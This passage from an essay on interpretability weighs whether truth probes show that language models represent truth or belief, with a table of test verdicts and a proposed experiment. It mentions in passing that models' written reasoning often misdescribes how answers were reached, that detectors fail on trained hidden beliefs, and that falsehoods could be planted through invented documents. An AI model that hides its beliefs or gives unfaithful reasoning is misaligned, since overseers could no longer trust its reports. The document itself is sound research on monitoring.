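A working truth probe would supply only part of such a log. Someone has to give it a sentence to test, so it can't detect a thought that nobody anticipated. It also has to distinguish belief from other attitudes. If a prompt says "Suppose that Paris is in Germany", a state that marks that claim as true might record only the supposition, much as the probes recorded Alice's opinion.

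Chalmers discusses methods that could supply other parts. Sparse autoencoders can find active concepts that nobody named in advance, but they mostly don't find propositions. Feng and colleagues (2024) used separate probes to find names and countries, and another to match each name with its country, which let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate description of the process that produced the answer. None of these methods alone shows whether the model believes the proposition.

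### The verdict on each test

The table applies the tests to the claim that a language model has a state representing whether a statement is true.

| Test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Partly passed | Researchers can name a token, layer and direction, but the direction changes with the layer and the instructions |
| Information | Passed for simple facts | Linear probes are nearly perfect on these, but much worse on counting and multi-step sums |
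| Use | Weak support | Specialised directions slightly raise the odds of the right answer, while the general one lowers them |
| Content | Undecided | Truth, common opinion and what a reliable writer would say nearly coincide in most of the data |
| Error | Not established | Probes trained on true labels can hide a model's mistakes, and activation-based detectors do badly on trained hidden beliefs |
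| Structure | Partly passed | Middle layers handle negation and conjunction, but this doesn't show that later processing uses those relations |
| Role | Open | Steering slightly changed the model's confidence on factual questions, but a belief should also affect advice and stories |

So it is reasonable to say that some models contain easily readable information about whether simple statements are correct. The claim that they represent truth is much stronger. Even the 2026 studies by Poulis and colleagues and Ying and colleagues used open models from 2024 with at most 70 billion weights, and earlier studies used older models. The leading models of late 2026 could well do better or worse.

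One experiment could help with several rows at once. Researchers could train a model on invented documents until it stably accepted some falsehoods that hardly anyone believes. They could then infer its degree of belief in many statements from its behaviour, as Smolin and Wilder do, and train a probe to predict that degree of belief instead of whether each statement is true. They would train the probe only on statements the model gets right and test it on the invented falsehoods. If the probe marked these as true, it would be following the model's beliefs and not the facts or common opinion. The researchers would have to read the internal state at the point where they measured the behaviour, since Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs can change while it reasons. They could then edit the state to correct one falsehood and see whether the model's advice changed along with its answer.
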